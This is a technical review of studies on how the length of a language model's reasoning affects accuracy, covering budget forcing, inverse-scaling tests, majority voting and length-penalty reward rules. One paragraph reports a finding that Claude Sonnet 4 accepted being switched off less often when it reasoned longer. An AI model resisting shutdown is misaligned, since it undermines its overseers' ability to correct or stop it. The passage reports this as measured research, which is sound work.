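A more direct test is to change how long a single model reasons, which Muennighoff and colleagues did with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker and writes "Wait" instead, so the model continues. In one example, their model s1-32B had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

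Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off when the program blocked the end marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The result helped make "Wait" a popular way to get better answers, but it came from a small test of a model trained by imitation. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning would benefit more.

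Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the method much further. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In one series on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980 tokens. On the harder MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 1.5 points between 2,657 and 4,983 tokens, then dropped to 78.3 per cent at 16,109 tokens, below the 83.2 per cent it scored without intervention.

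To explain the rise and fall, Ghosal and colleagues treat an answer as a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread *s*. The reward is another bell curve, with width *w* and its peak at the right answer. If the centres of the two curves are a distance *d* apart, the expected reward is

$$
\frac{e^{-d^2/(2V)}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}},\qquad V=s^2+w^2
$$

The table gives the expected reward when *w* is 1.

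| Spread of the model's answers | Centre is 2 away from the right answer | Centre is on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.357 |
| 1.5 | 0.120 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.097 |

If the model's typical answer is wrong, some variation among its answers improves accuracy because a few land near the right one, but too much variation scatters them too widely. If the typical answer is already right, any added variation lowers accuracy.

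Ghosal and colleagues suggest that each extra "Wait" makes the model's answers vary more. To test this, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they vary. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion produced by randomness rather than better reasoning.

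The entropy measurements support the claim that forced continuation makes answers less consistent. The claim about an illusion is weaker because it assumes that extra reasoning leaves the typical answer unchanged. It may move that answer towards the right one, as it did in the "raspberry" example. Placing answers on a line is also a loose analogy, since an AIME answer of 76 gets no credit when the right answer is 77.

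It is also unclear how far the decline applies to ordinary use. The program makes the model reconsider an answer it was about to give, perhaps many times in a row, and on GSM8K it stretched the reasoning to about 40 times its normal length. When the model continues without being forced to, the extra reasoning may be useful. The experiment shows that adding length regardless of the problem can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model's own long responses would have been more accurate if they were shorter.

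### Inverse scaling

Developers can also lengthen reasoning by asking for more of it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They were looking for inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and others were in its fellowship programme.

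"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" found little sign that longer reasoning made answers less accurate on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, so it used new tasks that might provoke the effect. The table gives the results for models asked to use a particular reasoning budget, and for o3 set to low, medium or high effort.

| Task | What happened as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|
| Count two objects, with irrelevant numbers in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable |
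| Count two objects, with irrelevant Python code in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80%; o3 improved |
| Answer a trivial question worded like a famous paradox | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse |
| Predict a student's grade from habits such as sleep and study | Errors grew for Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Solve a logic grid from a list of clues | Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse, then recovered; o3 was mostly noisy |

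In the counting tasks, the prompt might mention an apple and an orange, followed by several sentences about probabilities and a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In their reasoning traces, models consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

One of the paradox questions gives a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the Birthday Paradox and started applying its solution. Adding irrelevant puzzles tended to improve accuracy, especially for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise. The models go wrong here because they mistake the question for a different one, and longer reasoning gives them more room to work on that other question.

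The errors in the grade task are more realistic. Study time correlates with the actual grades at 0.73, and without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied on it most. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also sampled five responses to each question without asking for any particular length and ranked them by length. Accuracy often declined more steeply with length than it had when they controlled the reasoning budget. With five irrelevant statements in the counting task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest responses to 30 per cent for its longest, a drop that did not appear with controlled budgets. On the logic grids, every model did worse in its longer responses. They conclude that models are more prone to overthinking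 when they decide how long to reason than when the budget is set for them.

That conclusion goes too far. Ranking natural responses by length repeats the comparison Su and colleagues made, and a response in which the model gets distracted or contradicts itself early will end up both long and wrong. On the logic grids, the model worked through the clues systematically in the shortest traces, while in the longest it tested many hypotheses and second-guessed its deductions. This pattern could appear because longer reasoning caused the errors or because early confusion caused both the length and the errors. The experiments that requested a reasoning budget are better evidence that added reasoning does harm, but asking for thousands of tokens on a question about two pieces of fruit may suggest to the model that the question contains a trick.

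Gema and colleagues also tested models on questions about AI safety, measuring the share of responses that showed the desired attitude. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off 60 per cent of the time with little reasoning and 47 per cent with more. For o3, the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent with more reasoning. Gema and colleagues focused on this task because its trends were clear, while the trends in most of the other 14 tasks were flat or noisy.

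The tasks show that longer reasoning can make capable models worse, and that different models get worse in different ways. They don't show how often this happens in practice. Gema and colleagues built most of the tasks to isolate particular flaws, and say the tasks may not reflect how those flaws appear in more complex real use.

### Models trained to different lengths

These experiments all study models after training, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning should produce longer or shorter reasoning. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of the same models, varying how strongly training discouraged long responses.

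They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on mathematics problems, and the distilled model on programming problems too. On the distilled model, they compared GRPO's and DAPO's ordinary losses with three methods that favour shorter responses. On the other two, they used DAPO's loss with and without a length penalty that is stronger on questions the model usually solves. They tried several strengths of each method, which produced models with widely different average response lengths. Within each setting, every run had the same number of training steps.

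In many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best version with a length penalty scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with over 12,000. The distilled model peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics tests, with all three ways of favouring short responses. It also did so on two sets of programming problems.

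Nohara and colleagues checked two simpler explanations on the distilled model. Long responses might fail because they reach the token limit, so the researchers doubled the limit in testing from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The curve kept its shape, and about as many responses hit the new limit as the old one. Models that write briefly might do worse because they were trained on fewer tokens, so the researchers also compared models after equal computing time. Those with strong penalties had completed more training steps but still did worse.

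For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized version on most tests. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy rose almost steadily with length for two of the models, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that on such hard problems, even their longest-writing models had not reached the length at which further reasoning would do more harm than good. This fits the theory that the best length depends on the size of the task.

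This comparison is the most relevant to the dispute over training because training itself produced the different lengths, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A penalty that acts mainly on easy questions may also change which problems the model learns from, and a strong penalty may remove useful checks. Each point also appears to come from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the large gap on the 2024 AIME, since each score is based on 64 responses to each of 30 problems. But with only 30 problems, another set could give a different peak.

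### The most frequent answer and the single response

Nohara and colleagues then asked why accuracy stopped rising. They sampled 64 responses to each problem in the smaller mathematics tests and 16 to each problem in the other tests, then grouped the responses by answer. For code, they grouped programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. They measured sample accuracy, the share of responses that are right, and mode accuracy, the share of problems whose most frequent answer is right. They also measured mode leakage, the average share of responses that do not give the most frequent answer.

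Suppose two versions of a model each answer three problems ten times.

| Problem | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 right | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| B | 8 right, 2 different wrong answers | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| C | 3 right, 5 agree on one wrong answer, 2 others | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers |
| Sample accuracy | 70% | 57% |
| Mode accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
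| Mode leakage | 23% | 43% |

The version that reasons longer is less likely to be right in any single response. But its most common answer is right on all three problems, including C, where the other version usually gives one particular wrong answer.

Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests. As responses got longer, mode accuracy kept rising after sample accuracy had levelled off or started to fall, and the answers varied more. On Qwen3-4B-Base, mode leakage on MATH-500 rose steadily with length. On the other two models, it was high for short responses, lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy, and high again for long ones. Answers from these two models varied at short lengths because the models hadn't settled on one. At long lengths, the most frequent answer was right more often, but individual responses differed from it.

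Longer reasoning does seem to contain useful computation, as DeepSeek-AI argue, because it makes the most frequent answer correct on more problems. This also suggests that the gains are not all an illusion, at least for models trained to reason at different lengths. But someone who asks a question once gets a single response, and past a certain length, responses vary so much that a single one is less likely to be correct, even though the most frequent answer is right more often.

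On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base trained without a penalty wrote almost twice as much as the best penalized version and got fewer single responses right. A correctness reward is given for each response that is right, so at least some of the growth in length during training did not help the model earn it, unless the training problems differ from the test in this respect.

Nohara and colleagues did not test what causes the scatter. The model may abandon correct answers, as in the study of quantized models, or a longer chain of thought may give it more chances to make a mistake.

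### What this means for majority voting

Majority voting samples several responses and returns the most frequent answer. With enough responses, its accuracy approaches mode accuracy, so it recovers much of the accuracy a long-reasoning model loses when its answers vary from one response to the next. R1-Zero's higher score on the 2024 AIME with voting is an example of the gap between mode accuracy and the average accuracy of single responses.

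The right answer can win a vote with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common answer. On problem C, the version with longer reasoning is right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers all differ, so a large vote would usually pick the right answer. The version with shorter reasoning is right 30 per cent of the time but gives the same wrong answer more often than that, so a large vote would usually pick the wrong answer and lower its accuracy on that problem towards zero.

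Ghosal and colleagues recommend spending a token budget on several independent responses instead of one long one. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, voting among several responses raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.1 points over its normal response, while forcing the model to continue to the same length lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. This is strong evidence against forced continuation, but not against training a model to reason for longer, because such a model writes its long responses without interruption.

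Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting among 64 responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was less accurate than single responses from s1-32B, the model they built from it. More votes don't help when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, but better reasoning can.

The best length therefore depends on how many responses a user can generate. On the 2024 AIME, ten responses from the unpenalized Qwen3-4B-Base use as many tokens as about 18 from the best penalized version. For one response, the penalized model is clearly better. When many responses are put to a vote, the model that reasons longer may win if its most frequent answer is right more often. Nohara and colleagues did not compare the two models using the same total number of tokens, so the number of responses at which the advantage would switch is unknown. Voting is also hard to apply to proofs, essays and other tasks where two good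 responses rarely match.

### Evidence from larger models

The most detailed evidence comes from small models. Su and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters, Ghosal and colleagues up to 8 billion, and Nohara and colleagues up to 4 billion. A model that solves a quarter of AIME problems may give scattered answers for reasons that don't apply to a stronger model. Ghosal and colleagues leave tests of larger models to future work.

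Results from commercial systems mostly show large gains in accuracy from a little reasoning and smaller ones after that. In the arithmetic tests by Srivastava and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 made nearly all its gain between minimal and low reasoning effort.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes a comparison on questions that depend on recalling facts. It uses SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts.

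| Model and test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% | 477 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% | 64.9% | 675 |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 15.0% | 22.1% | 296 |
| GPT-5-mini, FRAMES | 22.0% | 47.1% | 425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% | 22.4% | 192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9% | 32.8% | 198 |

A few hundred tokens of reasoning brought large gains, especially on questions that needed several facts. The title refers to a different comparison, in which models that already reasoned were made to reason for longer. With reasoning, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell from 24.5 to 14.9 per cent for GPT-5 but rose from 29.1 to 48.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

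Higher effort can still help beyond that point. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, tested models on 1,555 questions about videos of indoor spaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 67.3 per cent at its default setting and 72.1 per cent at high effort. Its accuracy rose from 57.0 to 68.8 per cent on diagnosing faults in devices, a task that allowed web searches, but fell from 83.0 to 81.1 per cent on working out a room's layout. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that reasoning quality levels off after a moderate budget, so the gain at high effort may partly reflect better use of search.

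In the same tests, the reasoning versions of four open Qwen models scored slightly lower than the ordinary versions. The largest model's reasoning version scored 57.9 per cent, against 60.7 per cent for its ordinary version. Training that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems may teach long reasoning that doesn't transfer to questions about what a camera recorded.

Changing a commercial model's effort setting is closer to normal use than inserting "Wait" into its reasoning, because the developer presumably trained the model to respond to the setting. But developers rarely publish how a setting changes the reasoning, and outsiders can't retrain the model with a different penalty, as Nohara and colleagues did. None of these tests of commercial models reports mode accuracy, which is how often the model's most frequent answer is correct, at different effort levels. So when a large model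 stops improving at high effort, the tests don't show whether further reasoning has stopped helping, or whether the most frequent answer is correct more often while individual responses vary more.

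## Training models to reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens

Most methods for shortening responses change the correctness reward, which doesn't depend on length. Some withhold the reward from responses that pass a limit, some put a target length in the prompt, and some subtract an amount that grows with length. SAGE instead keeps the reward unchanged and adds shorter responses to each training group. Researchers usually test these methods on models that already reason at length, most often the ones DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, which limits what the results can show.

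### Caps and over-length penalties

The simplest change gives a response of *L* tokens no reward if it passes a limit *M*:

$$
R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right and } L\le M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Under GRPO, adding a token limit to the reward creates a training signal on some questions that otherwise have none. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all eight attempts, and four of the responses are longer than 4,000 tokens. If the reward depends only on correctness, every advantage is zero. If it also requires staying within 4,000 tokens, the four short responses get an advantage of +1 and the four long ones get −1.

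A developer can enforce a limit of 4,000 tokens in two ways. The first is to stop the model at the limit and count an unfinished response as wrong. The second is to let the model write more, for example up to 16,000 tokens, but give no reward for a right answer longer than 4,000. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, compared the two methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and found that stopping at 4,000 gave the better trade-off between accuracy and length. Both methods reward roughly the same responses, but the unrewarded ones averaged about 4,000 tokens with the first method and 6,000 with the second. The researchers suggest that a wide gap in length between rewarded and unrewarded responses teaches the model that short answers are right answers.

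In these runs, average length dropped quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000, then stayed near that level while accuracy improved or recovered. A developer who stops training after the drop may therefore see more of the accuracy loss than of the recovery.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue in *DLER* that a simple limit on output length is enough if the rest of the training is sound. They attribute earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimization. Their method normalizes rewards across the whole batch, loosens the clipping and samples questions dynamically. They report that it cut output length by more than 70 per cent and was more accurate than all earlier baselines.

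Wu and colleagues tested the published DLER models again, with up to 32,768 tokens per response.

| Model | Test | Original model | After DLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 35.8%, 3,354 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 84.0%, 5,483 | 87.1%, 1,777 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 55.1%, 13,088 | 50.6%, 3,241 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 92.2%, 4,026 | 92.4%, 1,438 |

The smaller model improved on both tests. The larger one kept its accuracy on the easier test but lost 4.5 points on the harder one, so better optimization did not fully prevent losses in accuracy.

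### Target lengths in the prompt

A fixed limit suits some questions better than others. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the length instead. They added an instruction to each training question to think for *n* tokens, with *n* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$
R_{\text{exact}}=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]-\alpha\,|n-L|
$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α was 0.0003. A right answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens therefore scores 0.7. If it misses by more than about 3,333 tokens, it scores less than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. The penalty also applies to answers shorter than the target, so this reward can teach a model to pad its reasoning. With a target of 3,000 tokens, a model that finishes correctly after 500 loses 0.75 points.

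Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained the model further with a reward that treats *n* as a maximum:

$$
R_{\max}=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\cdot\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n-L)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)
$$

A correct answer that uses exactly the maximum number of tokens scores 0.5. With the same α, the score rises to 1 for a correct answer about 1,667 tokens under the maximum and falls to 0 for one about 1,667 tokens over it.

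Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had already trained by reinforcement learning with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They trained it for 700 steps with the exact reward and 120 with the maximum reward, and limited responses to about 4,000 tokens. On mathematics problems, the average response length was within about 3 per cent of the target, but in that average, responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18 per cent. The average length was off by 21 per cent on general reasoning questions and 41 per cent on general knowledge questions, so the model's control of length only partly carried over to other subjects.

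The exact version of L1 was about one point less accurate than a copy of the model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length target. The maximum version matched that copy, often using about half as many tokens as the exact version. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that L1 would match the original 24,000-token model if trained with longer responses, which suggests it hadn't yet.

L1 was most useful at short lengths. When both had about 500 or 1,000 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing, the method Muennighoff and colleagues used. Across four mathematics tests, the maximum version averaged 47.8 per cent with 816 tokens per response, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 45.6 per cent with 840. Evidently, a model that learned to reason at length can also reason well in brief, at least in mathematics. L1 used words for self-correction and checking about twice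 as often per token when asked for 4,096 tokens as when asked for 512.

A commercial developer has also used the method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward, then about 100 with the maximum reward. The developers chose each budget from five values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens so that the model would learn length control sooner.

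### Penalties relative to other responses

A user may not know how many tokens a question needs. A length penalty can instead compare a response with the model's other attempts at the same question. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. As Wu, Xu and colleagues restate it, the rule places each response on a scale from 0 for the shortest in the group to 1 for the longest:

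$$
\lambda_i=\frac{L_i-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}},\qquad
R_i=\begin{cases}1+\alpha\,(0.5-\lambda_i) & \text{if right}\\ \min\big(0,\ \alpha\,(0.5-\lambda_i)\big) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}
$$

With α at 0.4, the value they used, a right answer earns 1.2 if it is the shortest response and 0.8 if it is the longest. A wrong answer earns 0 if it is the shortest and −0.2 if it is the longest. If every answer is wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives no signal, but this rule still favours shorter answers. In Wu, Xu and colleagues' runs, the Kimi rule did best when the trained model could use only 2,000 tokens per problem. With 32,000 tokens available, the model's accuracy stagnated or collapsed.

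Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize length only in right answers:

$$
R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Here μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to that question. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so even an extremely long response loses at most α.

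Suppose α is 0.2 and the right answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their mean is 2,000 and their standard deviation about 816.

| Response | (*L* − μ)/*s* | σ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.23 | about 0.95 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | +1.22 | 0.77 | about 0.85 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 |

If the right answers to a harder question were 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens long, they would earn the same three rewards, so the rule doesn't lower rewards just because a question needs long reasoning.

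To calculate a response's advantage, Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other responses in the group from its reward. For the four responses in the table, the right answers get about +0.37, +0.30 and +0.23, and the wrong one gets −0.90. All three right answers have positive advantages, so training makes even the longest one more likely. Without the wrong answer, the three advantages are about +0.08, 0 and −0.08, and training makes the longest answer less likely. So the penalty makes long right answers less likely mainly on questions that the model already solves reliably.

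They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the policy with the highest penalized reward still gets every question right, because a right answer of any length scores more than a wrong one. The proof assumes that the model can assign any probability to any response and that training finds the best policy. In real training, the model can lose accuracy before it reaches that policy.

GRPO can cause such a loss because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers are right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, so a smaller α shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally. In the example, the advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22 for any α. When Arora and Zanette added this division to their method, length and accuracy both fell sharply, and they left it out of their main experiments. Dr. GRPO also leaves out this division,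 but for a different reason.

Without the division, the strength of the penalty, α, controlled the trade-off between length and accuracy. Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled models for only 100 steps on 3,200 problems. With α at 0.1, the larger model's average response on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by about one point. With α at 0.2, its average response on the 2024 AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. The strongest penalty, 0.4, shortened responses fastest and reduced accuracy the most.

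Responses on both tests also shortened when the penalty, α, was zero. Compared with that run, a penalty of 0.2 saved another 22 per cent of tokens on the AIME and 77 per cent on GSM8K. These figures measure the penalty's effect better than the total reduction does, and the savings were largest on easy problems. Arora and Zanette also tried supervised training on the shortest right answers, and preference training that favoured the shortest right answer over the longest. Both appeared to do worse than cutting off the original model's responses at a token limit.

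### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) uses the share of right answers to a question as a measure of how easy it is. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, subtract an amount that grows with both length and that share. In the clearer form that Nohara and colleagues give,

$$
R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]-\beta\,L\,\max\!\left(p,\frac{1}{K}\right)
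$$

where *p* is the share of right answers and *K* is the number of attempts. With eight attempts and β at 0.00001, a 4,000-token response loses the following amounts.

| Right answers out of 8 | Weight on length | Penalty for 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.005 |

ALP's penalty per token is eight times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once in eight attempts. Because of the minimum of 1/*K*, ALP also penalizes length on unsolved questions.

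Standard GRPO partly undoes this weighting. All responses to a question have the same weight, so when they are all right or all wrong, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels the weight and leaves only the differences in length. Unless the training code skips questions the model never solves, ALP pushes the model to shorten its wrong responses to those questions about as strongly as its correct responses to easy ones.

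This division may also explain why such small penalties work. Xiang and colleagues set β to 0.0000001, which takes at most 0.0004 points from a 4,000-token response. That is negligible when a question gets both right and wrong answers, but when all the answers are right, the division can turn this small penalty into a full-sized advantage.

The rules differ most in how they treat long correct answers and long wrong ones. The table gives each rule's rewards for one group of four responses. The cap is 4,000 tokens, α is 0.4 for Kimi and 0.2 for Arora and Zanette, and β is 0.00001 for ALP.

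| Rule | Right, 1,000 tokens | Right, 6,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| ALP | 0.995 | 0.970 | −0.005 | −0.030 |

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with ALP for 100 steps. On MATH-500, its average response length fell from 2,326 to 646 tokens and its accuracy fell from 81 to 80 per cent. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, length fell from 3,906 to 2,254 tokens and accuracy rose from 22 to 24 per cent.

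The AIME result is weakened by a limit on length, because Xiang and colleagues stopped every test response at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens, so it usually reached or came close to that limit. When Wu and colleagues allowed the original model 32,768 tokens, it scored 40.3 per cent on the 2024 problems and 30.2 per cent on the 2025 ones. ALP made the model better at working within 4,096 tokens, but the comparison doesn't show that the model kept the accuracy it has when allowed more tokens.

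ALP made the model vary the length of its responses more between questions. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30 per cent of problems as on the easiest 30 per cent, compared with 2.41 times for the original model. The original model's ratio would probably have been higher without the limit, which shortened its responses to hard problems. The ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty and 2.81 for ThinkPrune, which lowers the training cap in stages from 4,000 tokens to 2,000. With L1's exact targets, it was 1.01, because L1 is trained to match the requested length on every problem.

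ALP also cut re-checking more than other parts of the reasoning. Average response length fell to 49 per cent of the original, while phrases for checking fell to about a third of their former number and phrases for backtracking fell to 38 per cent. Exploration and repetition fell roughly in line with length. Kang and colleagues found that re-checking rarely changed an answer.

### Penalizing only the excess

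A length penalty can discourage useful reasoning along with the waste. Dynamic Outlier Truncation, the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose for length shift, acts only on questions where every response in the group is right. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the response lengths and cuts off any response that exceeds

$$
T=\lfloor \mu+3\sigma\rfloor
$$

by at least 32 tokens. The checker then scores the shortened response again. If the cut removed the final answer, the response counts as wrong.

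Suppose a question has 32 correct responses, of which 31 are 1,000 tokens long and one is 5,000. The mean is 1,125 and the standard deviation is about 696, so the limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 3,212 tokens. The long response ends there without an answer, so it scores 0 and gets a strongly negative advantage. This can't happen in a group of ten or fewer, because no value in a group that small can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

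The table gives accuracy and average length on the 2024 AIME. Wu and colleagues trained one version of each model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per response and another with a cap of about 4,000.

| Model | Original | 8,000-token cap | 4,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 | 43.1%, 3,342 |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 | 62.6%, 4,903 | 54.8%, 2,958 |
| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 | 73.2%, 4,151 | 65.3%, 2,622 |

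With the looser cap, the smallest model became far more accurate using a third as many tokens, and the largest kept its accuracy using 40 per cent as many. With the tighter cap, the largest model lost 7.1 points on this test and 3.5 on the 2025 AIME, but none on MATH-500. The gains extended to programming problems, which were not in the training data. On LiveCodeBench, the looser cap raised the smallest model's accuracy from 16.4 to 22.6 per cent and cut its token use from 13,706 to 6,903.

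Most of the improvement in the 1.5-billion-parameter model came from parts of the training other than the truncation rule. When Wu and colleagues left out the rule but kept the 8,000-token cap and the rest of the recipe, the model scored 51.5 per cent with 6,879 tokens. That accounts for about 83 per cent of the reduction in length and nearly all the gain in accuracy. The rule provided the rest of the reduction with no apparent loss of accuracy. It is sensitive to its threshold, since training collapsed when they cut responses at one or two standard deviations above the mean length.

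The rule is more selective than a general length penalty about which responses it discourages, but it still gives a negative advantage to every token that remains in a truncated response, including the correct solution. DECS, presented as an oral paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), penalizes redundant tokens instead of whole responses, and SwAP penalizes individual steps. Penalizing only the redundant part doesn't discourage the steps that led to the answer.

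Penalizing only the redundant part of a response requires a way to identify it. During training, the reference answer can be used to find where the model first got the problem right, but some of the text after that point may be worth keeping. When Chen and colleagues shortened QwQ's responses, for example, it was worth keeping an extra solution after the first correct one. A penalty on redundant text can also remove useful checks if it counts all checking as redundant.

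### How shortening goes wrong

The most damaging failure is a collapse, in which a model stops reasoning almost entirely. Wu, Xu and colleagues caused one by training only on problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in at most four of eight attempts. Responses became very short and accuracy fell. Training only on the easier problems was stable, and on hard tests such as the 2025 AIME it worked about as well as training on all the problems.

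Their explanation is that few responses to hard problems earn a reward. With a 4,000-token limit, the ones that do are short, and GRPO gives them a large advantage because they are rare. The model can then learn from a handful of examples to write short responses.

They also left particular kinds of response out of the update, while keeping the limit of 4,000 tokens for a reward.

| Left out of training | Result |
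|---|---|
| All wrong answers | Responses collapsed, and the model stopped reasoning |
| Short wrong answers and long right ones | Similar collapse |
| All long responses, right or wrong | After about 200 steps, the model wrote very long and mostly wrong responses |
| Long right answers only | Somewhat longer responses and higher accuracy |

In both runs that collapsed, every short response still in training was correct and every long one received no reward, so the model could raise its reward by writing less. Including short wrong answers prevents this because short responses then sometimes fail too. Long responses also have to stay in the update, because otherwise nothing discourages the model from writing them.

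This may explain why Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the shorter responses reported for GFPO, a 2025 method that samples extra responses and trains only on the best of them by some measure, such as length. When they trained two models on the 8 shortest of 16 responses, both produced longer responses than without GFPO, especially late in training. They suggest that discarding the longest responses also discards the long wrong answers that would teach the model to avoid rambling. They also warn that averaging length after the filtering makes responses look shorter than they are, as happened in their own logs early in training.

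Another protection is to apply the length penalty only to right answers and give every wrong answer zero, as Arora and Zanette do. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that this had already proved more stable in an earlier method, Short-RL, but that the reason was still unknown. One likely reason is that penalizing long wrong answers pushes the model to give up sooner on questions that may need more reasoning. With every wrong answer at zero, a question the model can't solve would give no training signal.

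A length penalty applied too early in training can keep a model from learning to reason at length. Long, successful attempts are still rare at that stage, and the penalty can suppress them before they become common. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how Light-R1 limits its bonus for short correct answers to avoid a "length collapse" early in training. Another method in the survey adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy.

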